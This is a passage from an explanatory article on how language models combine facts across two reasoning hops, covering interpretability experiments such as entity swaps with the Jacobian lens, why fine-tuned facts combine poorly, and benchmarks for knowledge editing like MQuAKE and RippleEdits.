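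This is a single example, and the method gave the researchers satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Gurnee and colleagues have since run a similar test on 50 two-hop questions with newer models. They used the Jacobian lens to find the direction in the hidden states that corresponds to the bridge entity, then replaced it with the direction for a random alternative from the same category. For example, when the question asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. After the swap, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the answer that matched the new bridge entity in 54% of trials, and Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each did so in 70%.

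Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves, to test whether the direction for "spider" already includes some of the number 8. If it did, swapping that direction would change the answer directly, without any second hop, and both swaps should work at the same depth. But swapping the bridge entity took effect about 17% earlier, so the model apparently used the bridge entity before it had computed the answer.

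### Readable but not used

Swaps can also show that an entity readable inside the network has little effect on the answer. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma 3, an open model with four billion weights and 34 layers, and added questions about other cities. With the Jacobian lens, they could read which state the city is in from about layer 7 at the city's name, and from about layer 23 at the last word of the prompt. The logit lens didn't show the state at the city's name until layer 22.

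Texas can be read from the hidden states at both the city's name and the last word. When Zahedi and colleagues swapped one U.S. state for another at the city's name, the model gave the new state's capital in 92% of cases. The same swap at the last word worked in at most 8%, and in the Dallas question it made the model answer "California". They conclude that the model computes the capital from the state at the city's name, not from the copy at the last word.

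The 92% is stronger evidence than the 8%, because a swap can fail even when the model uses the information it targets. In the same study, swaps almost never worked on questions about antonyms, although replacing the word's entire hidden state with another word's succeeded in 80% of cases. The model was clearly using the word, but the direction obtained from the lens was not the right one. The state at the last word might likewise matter in a form that the swap didn't change.

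Gurnee and colleagues found a clearer case of information that a model holds but doesn't use for a particular task. They gave Spanish passages to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and could read the word "Spanish" inside the model whichever task they set. Swapping it for "French" changed the model's answer when they asked for the passage's language or for a famous author who wrote in it. When they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish after the swap.

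A probe trained to find the bridge entity may also pick up information that the model mostly doesn't use. In another experiment, Gurnee and colleagues split the hidden-state pattern for a bridge entity into two parts. The part made up of Jacobian-lens directions explained only about 10–15% of the pattern's variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when they prevented the swap from affecting the lens directions. This might help explain why Johnston and colleagues' probes could not distinguish models that memorised answers from models that combined facts.

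### What a changed answer proves

If altering a state changes the answer, the state affects the answer but doesn't necessarily contain the bridge entity. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* tested a small model on questions about capitals. Setting 12 neurons (single units in the MLP blocks) to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other questions made almost no difference, because the values were nearly the same on every question. The model therefore relied on these neurons even though they contained nothing specific to Paris or Stockholm.

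The same paper covers two-hop questions such as one about *The Lion King*, where the bridge entity is Simba and the answer is Scar. Copying the values of 12 selected neurons from the question about the main character made three small models begin their answer with the bridge entity in 26 of 32 cases. Copying the values of random neurons never had this effect. However, copying values from an unrelated two-hop question also made the right answer much less likely, so the original intervention worked partly by disrupting the computation. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* also reports that in many cases, two non-overlapping groups of neurons could each change the model's preference to the bridge entity, so finding one such group doesn't show that it is the only place where the model represents Simba.

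"Sacramento" is better evidence than the loss of "Austin" alone would be, because simply disrupting the network would be unlikely to produce the capital of the state the researchers had inserted. In Ann's case, the equivalent test would be to replace Acme with Bolt inside the network and see whether the answer changes from Lyon to Turin. We would learn much less if the model only became unsure about Lyon.

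### Answers that appear before the bridge entity

*Layer-Order Inversion* presents evidence, from questions with two to four hops, that the final answer can appear in earlier layers than the bridge entities. On four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, Patchscopes could decode the final answer at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, but the first bridge entity at the subject only from layer 5.6. If each hop had to wait for the one before it, the bridge entities should appear first, because an answer that is complete at layer 4 can't depend on a bridge entity that the model computes at layer 5 or later.

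In two-hop questions, the bridge entity appeared at layer 4.6 on average, before the answer at layer 10.1. But among questions for which both entities were readable, the answer came before the first bridge entity in 37% of two-hop questions and 70% of four-hop questions.

The paper proposes a "recall-and-extract" account instead. Early MLP blocks bring up many facts related to the text so far, including facts from later hops. At the word "Ann", they might bring up both Acme and Lyon. Later words such as "city" make some of these facts more likely to come up. Attention blocks in deeper layers then select the information that fits the question. On this account, the bridge entity usually comes before the answer, but the model may have a guess at the answer before it has identified every bridge entity.

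There are several reasons to be cautious about the inversion:

- Patchscopes often produces common names, such as countries, when given a state from an early layer, and these may match the right answer by accident. Two filters for such cases reduced the gap of 1.4 layers in Llama 3 to 0.2 and 0.8 layers.
- GPT-J, the other model in the study, showed no inversion of this kind on average. On four-hop questions, the first bridge entity appeared at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5.
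- Patchscopes may itself help to derive the answer. It inserts the state into every layer of the second run in turn, including early ones, so the state can pass through most of the network again, as in back-patching. If a state contains "Ann", "employer" and "city" but not yet "Lyon", the second run might supply the missing steps.

In the same paper, the researchers also disrupted the early states at the last few tokens and measured how much less likely the right answer became. In GPT-J, this had a larger effect than disrupting the subject, especially with more hops. In Llama 3, it had a much smaller effect than disrupting the subject. Llama 3 therefore seems to depend on the early answers less than GPT-J does, even though they are most noticeable in Llama 3.

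Both accounts can explain back-patching. Biran and colleagues think it gives the second hop access to layers it had missed, while on the recall-and-extract account it strengthens the early recall of later facts. The order of steps is much clearer in an arithmetic example from Gurnee and colleagues. As Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens showed 21, then 42 and finally 49 as the top result in successive layers, and patching confirmed this order. But the model is unlikely to have a direct association between that expression and 49, and it may well have one between a famous landmark and a capital, so it may not answer two-hop questions in the same stepwise way.

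The order in which entities become readable is weak evidence about whether a model derives its answer, especially for two-hop questions, because it can also make composition look like a memorised shortcut. When Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma for the capital of the country containing a given city, the capital became readable at the last word no later than the country in 77% of cases, as expected if the model had memorised a link from the city to the capital. But swapping the country at the city's name gave the new country's capital in 98% of cases, which suggests that Gemma used the country to derive its answer.

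### When a direct link and a derivation both contribute

*Layer-Order Inversion* describes the probability of an answer as a sum over the different routes to it. For Ann's city, this gives approximately

*P*(Lyon) ≈ *P*(hops) · *P*(Acme | Ann, employer) · *P*(Lyon | Acme, city) + *P*(direct) · *P*(Lyon | direct) + other routes

The first term is the derivation through Acme, weighted by how likely the model is to take that route. The second is the direct association between Ann and Lyon. An agent whose belief base contains the conclusion as well as the premises keeps the conclusion about Lyon when it gives up a premise about Acme. A network has no rule that guarantees this. Both routes add to the same residual stream, so the answer depends on their relative strength.

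Suppose the derivation adds 3 to the score from which the model calculates the probability of "Lyon", and the direct link adds 2. If an edit changes the bridge entity from Acme to Bolt, the derivation adds 3 to the score for "Turin" instead, while the direct link still adds 2 to the score for "Lyon". Considering only these two cities, the model gives Turin a probability of 73%. If the direct link had added 4, Turin would get 27%. In both cases, before the edit, the model would have answered "Lyon" and a researcher could have read "Acme" from its hidden states.

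It therefore makes sense to treat derivation as a matter of degree. Someone who plans to edit Ann's employer needs to know whether the derivation is strong enough to override the direct link. Swaps give only partial evidence of this, because they often insert the new entity at more than its normal strength. Zahedi and colleagues inserted four times as much of the new state as they removed of the old one. In a test by Gurnee and colleagues on single facts about countries, months, animals and numbers, doubling the strength of the swap raised the number of successes from 76 to 101 out of 192. A strong swap shows that the model can get from the new bridge entity to its attribute, but at normal strength the same route might not override a direct link.

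Copying a whole hidden state from another prompt avoids this exaggeration. But copying the hidden state at "Oakland" into the question about Dallas also brings in any direct association between Oakland and Sacramento. Zahedi and colleagues came closer to separating the city's effect from the state's by swapping only the city's name in the hidden state. This changed the answer in 65% of the US cases, compared with 92% when they swapped the US state instead. In those layers, the answer seems to depend more on Texas than on Dallas, although the model may have already used the city's name in earlier layers.

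Suppressing the derivation might be a better way to measure the direct link. According to Anthropic's summary of work by Gurnee and colleagues, Claude could still recall simple facts but lost its more complex reasoning abilities when the researchers suppressed the representations that the Jacobian lens finds. If a model still named Ann's city with these representations suppressed, it would probably have a direct link to Lyon that is strong enough to produce the answer alone. Researchers would first have to test this method on models whose stored facts they know, because the lens misses many concepts that take more than one token, and some derivations may not use these representations at all.

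## Why do newly taught facts combine worse than facts from pretraining?

The experiments on Claude, Llama and Gemma used facts that the models had learned in pretraining. To add a new fact afterwards, such as that Ann now works at Bolt, people often use fine-tuning, a short round of further training. The model may then recall the new fact perfectly but be unable to combine it with another.

### Two new facts that don't combine

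Balesni and colleagues tested this with invented married couples. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on facts about each couple. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. Each fact came in 30 wordings so that the models would learn the fact and not just a sentence. For 450 of the 693 couples, the training data also included two-hop questions such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", with and without written reasoning. For the other 243, the models trained only on the single facts and saw the two-hop questions only in the test.

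The models recalled the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out their reasoning, but when they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance. For the two models whose probabilities the researchers could inspect, the right answers were about as unlikely as answers taken at random from other questions. An earlier version of the paper called this failure the "two-hop curse".

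The order of the layers doesn't seem to explain why newly taught facts combine worse. A model may identify Hay only after the layers that store her birthplace have run. But if facts were stored in layers at random, about half the pairs would be in the right order, and the models should have answered about half the questions correctly. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order in Llama by training only the layers up to 12 on the marriages and only layers 12 to 24 on the birthplaces. Accuracy without written reasoning stayed at chance.

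In another attempt, they rewarded Llama for representing Hay in layer 10 once it had read the words that describe her. Llama learned to do this for the couples in its training questions, but not for the other couples. The reward also did nothing to make later layers use Hay to look up a city.

### One new fact and one old one

The models did better when only one of the facts was new. Balesni and colleagues taught Llama 3 8B roughly 20 facts at a time that linked fictional people to real things. One such fact was that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. They then asked for something the model might know from pretraining, such as who created that language.

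Across 17 sets of such facts, the model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, and immediately answered roughly 20% of the two-hop questions. So when it knew both facts, it combined them at most about three times in ten. That rate is still low, but the model must have combined the facts internally, because no document could have linked these fictional people to the answers.

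Balesni and colleagues found this surprising and didn't explain it. A new fact did combine with an old one, which is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning stores facts in a form unsuitable for reasoning. But the new fact always came first in the chain in their tests, and research on smaller models suggests that the order matters a great deal.

Two new facts also combined to some extent when the training data put them one after the other in the same document. This may not be composition, because a model that sees Russ and Showing together can learn a direct link between them. In belief-change terms, the conclusion would then be in the base. Accuracy fell but stayed above chance when facts about three other couples separated the two facts, and it fell to chance with ten other couples. Even then, the model gave the right answers somewhat higher probability than random ones, but it would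 also do this if it had merely linked Russ to every city in the document.

### Grokking

Controlled research on this problem goes back to Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They trained an eight-layer transformer from scratch on 2,000 invented entities with 20 facts each. All 40,000 facts appeared in training on their own, and 95% of them were also combined with each other in two-hop questions. Below, the 95% are called "practised" facts and the remaining 5% "isolated" facts.

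After about 14,000 training steps, the model answered over 99% of its training questions correctly, but at most 9.2% of new questions about practised facts. With around 50 times as much training, it answered nearly all of the new questions correctly. Such delayed improvement, long after a model has fitted its training data, is called grokking.

Wang and colleagues explain it by how much each solution has to store. In one of their main experiments, the training set contained 7.2 two-hop questions per practised fact. Memorising everything would have meant storing about 314,000 items, compared with at most 78,000 for the single facts and their second copies. Memorising is quicker to learn, but training also includes a mild pressure towards smaller weights, which gradually favours the solution that stores less. If this explanation is right, a higher ratio of two-hop questions to single facts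 should speed up the change, and it did. With a ratio of 18, the model answered 96.7% of new questions correctly before it had finished fitting its training data. A larger training set with the same ratio made no such difference.

The model never learned to combine two isolated facts, even after two million training steps. We would expect this if the upper layers have no second copy of isolated facts.

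Wang and colleagues trained a model on a different task, comparing two entities, for example by age. It succeeded even when both ages were isolated facts, which shows that such facts aren't simply stored badly. The model can look up both ages at once in its lower layers because neither lookup depends on the other. Greenblatt found a similar contrast in much larger models, which could add two recalled numbers far more reliably than they could use one fact to find the next.

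### Why the second hop is harder

Both facts in Wang and colleagues' test were isolated. Ye and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues also mixed isolated facts with practised ones, and found that the isolated facts worked only as first hops. The table shows Zhang and colleagues' results for an ordinary eight-layer network and for their looped one.

| First fact | Second fact | Ordinary network | Looped network |
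|---|---|---|---|
| Practised | Practised | 100% | 100% |
| Isolated | Practised | over 80% | 97% |
| Practised | Isolated | almost 0% | 97% |
| Isolated | Isolated | almost 0% | 84% |

Ye and colleagues attribute the success of isolated first hops to the order in which a transformer reads. Their two-hop questions had the form "Ann, employer, city", and their single facts began "Ann, employer". The input is the same up to the word "employer", so the hidden states are too, and learning the single fact also trains the first hop. This doesn't work for the second hop, because the model learns "Acme, city" from text that contains the word "Acme", and the two-hop question doesn't contain it.

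They regard even the success on the first hop as somewhat accidental. It occurred when 80% of the facts were practised, but not when 50% or 30% were. It may also depend on the artificial word order, since the English phrase "the city of Ann's employer" puts the second relation first.

Zhang and colleagues studied what the upper layers learn from single facts. When their model answered a one-hop question, it had found the answer by layer 5, and a linear function could predict almost exactly what the remaining layers would do with it. For two-hop questions, this kind of function was much less accurate. When the researchers stopped the top three layers from using attention to get information about the starting point of the last step, accuracy hardly fell on one-hop questions but dropped almost to zero on two-hop questions.

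Training on "Acme is in Lyon" therefore seems to teach the upper layers only to output "Lyon" once the lower layers have found it. To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained the upper layers further on the isolated facts. The inputs were hidden states for the entity and the relation, in the form they take when the model is partway through answering a two-hop question. The model then did substantially better on the two-hop questions it had failed, even though it had never been trained on a two-hop question about those facts.

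Looping removes most of the failure without this extra training. When both facts were isolated, a Llama-style looped network still got only 54% right with the same artificial data, and the two types of network got 62% and 66% with facts from Wikidata.

### People the model has never practised on

Karmim and colleagues, in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found the same failure with ordinary sentences. They wrote biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six details such as a birth city and an employer, plus a friend and an enemy. They split the people into two halves, with no friendships or enmities between them. A small GPT-2 model that had trained only on the biographies recalled 97% of the single facts but correctly answered about 1% of the two-hop questions. Models up to six times as large did no better.

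The researchers then tried nine ways of adding text about the first half to the pretraining data. Eight included statements about someone's friend or enemy, who wasn't always named. For example, "Marcus Halloway's friend was born in Ashford" doesn't name the friend, Delia Crane. The table shows five of the nine mixtures, starting with the one mentioned earlier.

| Text added about the first half | Two-hop accuracy, first half | Two-hop accuracy, second half |
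|---|---|---|
| Sentences that don't name the friend or enemy | 54% | 1% |
| Sentences that name them | 2% | 2% |
| Database-style entries that don't name them | 71% | 1% |
| Database-style entries that name them | 2% | 2% |
| All four | 76% | 1% |

No mixture raised accuracy for the second half above 2%. Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model can combine facts about a person only if pretraining included that person in two-hop statements.

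The 76% is weaker evidence of composition than it looks, because the sentence about Marcus Halloway's friend states the answer to the two-hop question and the model could have memorised it. The test questions were new only in that the later fine-tuning left them out. Memorisation would also explain why accuracy on three-hop questions stayed at 1–2%, and why statements that named the friend didn't help on their own.

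A breakdown by type of fact supports the same conclusion. The model with all four kinds of added text could name only 60% of people's friends and enemies, but answered 76% of the questions about those friends and enemies. The paper also reports that this model scored 99% on single facts overall, which is hard to reconcile with the 60%. The failure on the second half is much stronger evidence, because the model had learned most of the single facts about these people and had no two-hop answers to memorise.

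### Exposure, layers or representation?

These experiments suggest three reasons a new fact fails to combine with others. The model may need exposure to the fact in two-hop examples. The fact may be missing from the layers that perform the second hop. Or the bridge entity may reach those layers in a form they can't use.

Exposure to two-hop examples helps, but it isn't necessary. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) trained an ordinary eight-layer network to combine isolated facts without it. They presented each fact a second time with a meaningless placeholder, which moved the fact's relation to the position where a two-hop question has its second relation. Accuracy on two-hop questions about isolated facts eventually became almost perfect, but it stayed near zero without the shifted copies.

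Shifting only the isolated facts wasn't enough. The practised facts also had to appear in the same format, and the network still needed two-hop questions about them. Venuto and Venuto suggest that the practised facts connect the new format with the second hop, and that the isolated facts then benefit from this connection. Their main experiment used only 200 entities, and a trick that depends on exact positions may not work in ordinary prose. But like the extra training by Zhang and colleagues, it shows that an ordinary transformer can use a particular fact in a two-hop answer without training on two-hop examples of that fact. Karmim and colleagues could not have discovered this, because all nine of their mixtures left the text about the second half of the people unchanged.

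The layers explanation is also incomplete. Balesni and colleagues put the second fact in later layers, and it made no difference. Zhang and colleagues tried something similar in their small network by training the upper layers on all the single facts, using the network's initial representations of the entities as words. The network then answered nearly all questions that combined a practised first fact with an isolated second fact, but only about 4% of those where both were isolated. Balesni and colleagues' test questions also combined two isolated facts, so we might expect their model to fail too, although a fine-tuned Llama differs from a small network in many other ways.

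Balesni and colleagues suspect the problem lies in how the model represents the bridge entity, which links the two facts. When a model learns that Russ's spouse is Hay, it learns a representation of Hay that leads it to output her name. When it learns where Hay was born, it starts from her name as an input. To answer a two-hop question, the model has to use the output of the first lookup as the input to the second, and the two representations may not match.

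Measurements by Zhang and colleagues support this. They compared the hidden state for a bridge entity halfway through a two-hop question with the state for the same entity when its name appeared in the input. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two states point in the same direction, was about 0 in their ordinary network and 0.81 in the looped network. But a consistent representation isn't sufficient. Ye and colleagues found that in larger models, or with three-hop questions, the representations of a bridge entity became consistent well before the model learned to use them.

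The three explanations are therefore compatible. The second hop works only if the layers that perform it have access to the fact and receive the bridge entity in a form they can use. Two-hop training examples can help a network meet both conditions, as can shifted copies of single facts and looped layers. Other researchers examine whether the problem lies in how the training text states the new fact.

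Language models are trained to predict every word, which may create a further obstacle. After "Ann's employer's", the next word is "city" or some other relation, so training pushes the network to predict a relation at a point where it could usefully be working out that the employer is Acme. In one looped model built by Zhang and Chen, this prevented the network from combining isolated facts at all. When they stopped training it to predict that one word, all four runs learned to combine the facts, with peak accuracies of 81–98%, but accuracy later fell to 1–13%.

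### From small networks to large models

It is unclear how much of this applies to large models. Grokking seems to require many two-hop examples per fact, and Zhang and colleagues put the threshold at about 5.4. They report that the facts behind 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set of questions based on Wikipedia, provide only about 0.5 per fact. If real text is similar, large models shouldn't learn to combine facts in this way, but they do combine some.

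Pretraining text may give large models more practice than such counts suggest. People often refer to things by description, as in "the city where her company is based", and long documents put related facts near each other. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether such text could replace deliberate two-hop examples.

A model that can answer unusual questions may still need to have seen the facts involved used as steps in reasoning. To link technetium to the chemistry laureate of 1943, it may be enough that some training texts use technetium's atomic number, 43, as a first step and others use the list of laureates as a second step, even if no text connects the two. When an engineer adds a fact by fine-tuning, the model hasn't seen it used this way unless the engineer provides such texts.

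Balesni and colleagues' experiments are closer to practice because they used English sentences and deployed models. But those models date from 2024, and the training data always contained the same ratio of two-hop questions to single facts, so a different mixture might have worked. The latest models are also much better at combining facts they learned in pretraining. If GPT-6 Astra runs some of its layers twice, as rumoured, it may combine newly taught facts better than GPT-4o does.

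### Facts that a model can recall but not reason from

In logic, any sentence in a belief base can serve as a premise wherever an inference calls for it. The small networks don't work like this. Let *B* be the facts a model can recall, *B*₁ the facts it can use as a first hop, and *B*₂ the facts it can use as a second hop. The two-hop conclusions it can reach in one forward pass are then

{(*x*, *r*₁, *r*₂, *z*) : (*x*, *r*₁, *y*) ∈ *B*₁ and (*y*, *r*₂, *z*) ∈ *B*₂ for some *y*}

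In an ideal reasoner, *B*, *B*₁ and *B*₂ are the same set. In the ordinary eight-layer networks, *B*₁ eventually includes most of *B*, but *B*₂ includes only the practised facts. "Acme is in Lyon" might be in *B* and *B*₁ but not in *B*₂. The model could then answer where Acme is, and perhaps which country Acme's city is in, but not which city Ann's employer is in.

The networks failed to combine isolated facts because the premise was missing from the layers that needed it. They could already combine practised facts, so they had a general way of chaining two facts, unlike the agents in Konolige's logic, which have the premise but lack the rule for using it. Zhang and colleagues got the networks to combine isolated facts too by training the upper layers on those single facts alone.

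A model can also use a fact as a premise when no training text has stated it. Ye and colleagues removed some single facts from training but kept two-hop questions that depended on them, and the model could supply the missing facts when asked. A model might similarly work out Ann's employer from statements about her employer's city, founder and products.

*Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It* (2026) draws a similar distinction for looser inferences, such as guesses based on a statistical pattern. It calls a fact active if it supports generalisation beyond recall of the fact itself, and inert if the model can recall it but doesn't generalise from it in a given task. How easily a linear method could read the facts from the model before fine-tuning predicted this generalisation better than how well the model recalled them. A recall test may therefore be a poor guide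 to whether a newly taught fact will affect anything else the model says.

Written reasoning largely avoids the problem, because the second step then requires only that "Acme is in Lyon" be in *B*. This would explain why Balesni and colleagues' models could combine facts when they reasoned in writing, but could not combine the same facts at all when they had to answer immediately.

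## Should an edit change the premise, the conclusion or both?

When Ann leaves Acme in Lyon for Bolt in Turin, an engineer can edit what the model holds about her employer (a premise), her city (the conclusion), or both. If the model already holds that Bolt is in Turin, and each edit changes only its target, the model's answers about Ann's employer and city after an edit depend on whether it only derives her city or also stores it.

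| What the engineer edits | Model that only derives the city | Model that also stores the city |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Bolt, Turin | Bolt, possibly still Lyon |
| City | Acme, Turin | Acme, Turin |
| Employer and city | Bolt, Turin | Bolt, Turin |

Editing only the employer is therefore risky unless the engineer knows that the model derives the city. Editing both facts gives the right answers either way, but it can leave the model storing a city that it used to derive. If Ann later moves to a firm in Geneva, editing her employer again may not update her city.

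### What a new conclusion leaves open

If the engineer edits only the conclusion, so that Ann now works in Turin, the reason may be that Ann changed jobs or that Acme moved. The reason affects other answers, because if Acme moved, Ann's colleagues probably work in Turin too.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *EVEDIT*, describe what is missing as a deduction anchor, the set of old beliefs that an edit takes as fixed. Let *K* be the model's old beliefs, *E* the edit and *A* the anchor. The edit then removes every old belief whose negation follows from the anchor and the edit together:

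removed = {*p* ∈ *K* : not-*p* ∈ Cn(*A* ∪ *E*)}

Assuming that people work where their employer is, the implications of the edit "Ann works in Turin, not in Lyon" depend on the anchor. If the anchor contains "Acme is in Lyon", the edit implies that Ann has left Acme, and if it contains "Ann works at Acme", the edit implies that Acme has left Lyon.

Liu, Yu and colleagues argue that earlier work on editing implicitly assumed one of two anchors, and that neither is adequate. With an empty anchor, the edit removes "Ann works in Lyon" but keeps both premises, which imply it again. The other anchor contains every old belief that doesn't contradict the edit by itself, including both premises, which contradict the edit when combined. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so an agent that believes everything its beliefs imply would have to believe every statement.

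A language model is more likely to become unsure than to change either the premise or the conclusion. In one experiment, researchers put statements in the prompt that placed one city near a city in another country, then asked which country the first city is in. The models became less certain of their answers, and the drop in certainty appeared to be larger in models that reason better. Since the statements were in the prompt, the experiment doesn't show what happens when someone edits the weights.

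The effect of editing a premise also depends on which other facts are held fixed. After learning that Ann works at Bolt, an agent could keep the belief "Ann works in Lyon" by concluding that Bolt has moved there. But most people would take Bolt's location as fixed, so this edit is much less ambiguous than one that changes only Ann's city.

### Is editing the premises ever enough?

Yang and colleagues argue that if models recall complex facts instead of inferring them, editing only the base facts will never be enough, because the changes can't spread to the complex facts. This is slightly too strong for a model that both recalls and infers them, since the inferred answer may override the stored one.

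The evidence on whether models recall or infer such facts is mixed. Yang and colleagues found strong signs of both hops for only a minority of question types, and models can answer many two-hop questions through shortcuts. But in most of Anthropic's trials, swapping the bridge entity inside Claude changed the answer to match, so the model evidently had no stored answer strong enough to override the swap. The argument therefore applies to only some facts.

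Editing a premise may fail to change a conclusion because the model has stored the conclusion separately. Even if the model infers the conclusion, the edit may not reach the state that the inference uses. Editing experiments can help to separate these two problems. If the conclusion is stored, the model should keep giving the old answer even when the edit does reach that state.

### Measuring the consequences of an edit

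Two benchmarks from 2023 shaped most later tests. One of them, *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023), took chains of two to four facts from Wikidata, changed at least one fact in each, and asked about the end of the chain. In one example, the edits change the creator of *WALL-E* from Andrew Stanton to James Watt and move the headquarters of Watt's employer, the University of Glasgow, to Beijing. When asked where the employer of *WALL-E*'s creator has its headquarters, the model should then answer Beijing instead of Emeryville, the home of Pixar.

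The benchmark has 9,218 chains with invented changes and 1,868 with real changes that happened between 2021 and 2023. Each chain has three wordings of its question, and a model gets credit if it answers any of them correctly.

On a subset of 3,000 chains of facts with invented changes, GPT-J, an open model with six billion weights, answered 40.5% of the multi-hop questions before any edits. MEMIT, a method that rewrites MLP blocks in several layers, made the model state 96.2% of the new facts, but its accuracy on the multi-hop questions fell to 7.0%. With ROME, which edits a single layer, accuracy was 7.4%. Missing facts can't explain much of the drop, since the model could recall every fact in 91.3% of the chains after the MEMIT edits.

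*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) tested a wider range of consequences. Its benchmark, RippleEdits, covers six kinds. The table shows each kind for the edit "Ann works at Bolt".

| Kind of consequence | Example question | Right answer after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Is Ann one of Bolt's employees? | Yes |
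| Compositionality I | In which city is Ann's employer? | Turin |
| Compositionality II | Where does Ben's wife (Ann) work? | Bolt |
| Subject aliasing | Where does Ann work? (using her full name) | Bolt |
| Preservation | What other job does Ann have? | Unchanged |
| Relation specificity | Where was Ann born? | Unchanged |

The edits cover 2,000 recent facts, 1,000 random ones and 1,000 about popular subjects, and each edit has about 19 to 27 test questions. Cohen and colleagues scored only successful edits, and only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit. Models edited by changing their weights averaged between 38% and 66% correct, depending on the model and the editing method. But when the question only used another name for the subject, they got at least 86.8% right in every setting.

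*ChainEdit* (2025), which describes a method for spreading edits through logical rules, calls logical generalization the most challenging kind, but this seems to depend on the editing method. In GPT-2, ROME scored 26.5% on logical generalization and about 38% on each kind of composition. MEND, which uses a second network to adjust the update, scored 39.1% on logical generalization but only 17.0% and 13.6% on the two kinds of composition.

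Cohen and colleagues also examined 200 wrong answers from each of three models edited with ROME. Only 20.5% to 27% were the model's old answer. The rest were other wrong answers, unrelated text or replies such as "unknown". So stored conclusions that survive the edit can't be the main reason for these failures. The share of old answers may be somewhat higher among questions whose answers should have changed, because the sample could also include questions whose old answer was still correct. But a model can also give the old answer without having stored it, by deriving it from the old employer if the edit did not reach that step.

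Edits can also damage facts that should stay the same. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports that, with five editing methods, this damage was more common for facts that lay close to the edited fact in the layer being changed. With most methods, edits spread better to related facts whose representation in the weights had become entangled with the edited fact during pretraining. These are only correlations, but they suggest why it is hard to change Ann's city to Turin without also changing her former colleagues' city to Turin.

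### When the answer is the edited word

The *WALL-E* example has a weakness as a test of reasoning. The edit to the university's location trains the model to output "Beijing", which is also the right answer here, so the model may give that answer without combining facts.

Suppose Ann works at Acme. If Acme moves to Turin, an engineer can train the model on "Acme is in Turin" and then ask for the city of Ann's employer. The answer, "Turin", appears in the edit. If Ann instead takes a job at Bolt, which is already in Turin, the engineer trains the model on "Ann works at Bolt" and asks the same question. The answer is still "Turin", but the edit doesn't contain that word. Only the second case tests whether the model can use a new fact as a premise to derive another.

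Most two-hop questions in MQuAKE are the easy kind, where the answer is the edited word itself. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (Shi, 2026) found that 241 of 300 test cases were of this kind. Models fine-tuned on the new facts got 81–89% of them right, but only about 30% of the questions where the new entity was just a bridge to the answer. The table compares the two measures, with ranges across three models of seven to eight billion weights.

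| Method | All multi-hop questions | New entity is only the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the new fact | 67–71% | 30% |
| CaKE, which adds practice questions written by another model | 73–75% | 27–34% |
| Self-distillation on multi-hop questions | 70–75% | 34–38% |
| LEGIBLE, which controls how the model represents the new fact | 79–83% | 62–71% |

Before editing, these models combined the original facts in the second kind of question 51–54% of the time. CaKE therefore has a higher overall average than plain fine-tuning, but it is no better at making a new fact usable as a first hop.

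Shi's results also suggest that stored conclusions don't cause all of these errors. In 25–56% of the errors on bridge questions, models edited by fine-tuning or CaKE answered with the bridge entity, such as "Bolt" when asked for Ann's city. When Shi inserted the original model's representation of the new entity into edited versions of Qwen2.5, accuracy on one form of these questions rose from 21–28% to 54–55%. For most of the questions this corrected, a strong stored answer can't have been what prevented the right one.

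RippleEdits has the same problem as MQuAKE. *PropMEND* (Liu, Durrett and Choi, 2025) divided its questions by whether the answer appears word for word in the edit. Among questions whose answers depend on the edit, 46% had answers that did. Updating all the weights of a small Llama model on the new fact raised its accuracy on these questions from 11.6% to 76.0%, while its accuracy on the others fell from 9.2% to 7.8%. A combined average would have risen from about 10% to 39%, hiding the failure on questions whose answers weren't in the edit.

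### Changing only the premise and reasoning in writing

One way to avoid editing every conclusion is to change the premise and let the model write out the reasoning from there. In MQuAKE, this helped, but accuracy stayed below the unedited model's. A chain of thought raised GPT-J's accuracy after ROME edits from 7.4% to 19.9%, about half the unedited model's accuracy. On edits that reflected real changes in the world, it raised accuracy after MEND edits from 16.0% to 38.2%, compared with 46.8% before editing.

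Written reasoning can help only if the model writes the new fact at that step, and an edit may work for only a few wordings of a question. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues, 2026) reports that after ROME edits, Qwen3-32B gave the new fact for 90.3% of the original questions but only 37.7% of rephrased ones.

Zhong and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving the weights unchanged and keeping the edits in an external list. In their system, MeLLo, the model breaks a question into steps and proposes an answer to each, and a search program retrieves the most relevant edit from the list. If the edit contradicts the proposed answer, the model uses the edit. With GPT-3.5, this gave 52.1% accuracy when the list held the edits for one chain, and 30.9% when it held the edits for 3,000 chains. On real changes the drop was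 much smaller, from 91.1% to 85.5%.

A model can reach the right final answer through wrong steps, so *PokeMQA* (2023) introduces a stricter score that counts a question as solved only if every intermediate answer is also correct. This score can't be used when the model answers without writing out its steps.

An even simpler method is to put the new fact in the prompt. Cohen and colleagues wrote "Imagine that" before it, and GPT-3 then averaged 78–90% across the three parts of RippleEdits, better than any of the weight edits they tried on other models. But prompt space is limited, and the weights still contain the old fact, so without the prompt or the external list, the model would again answer that Ann works at Acme.

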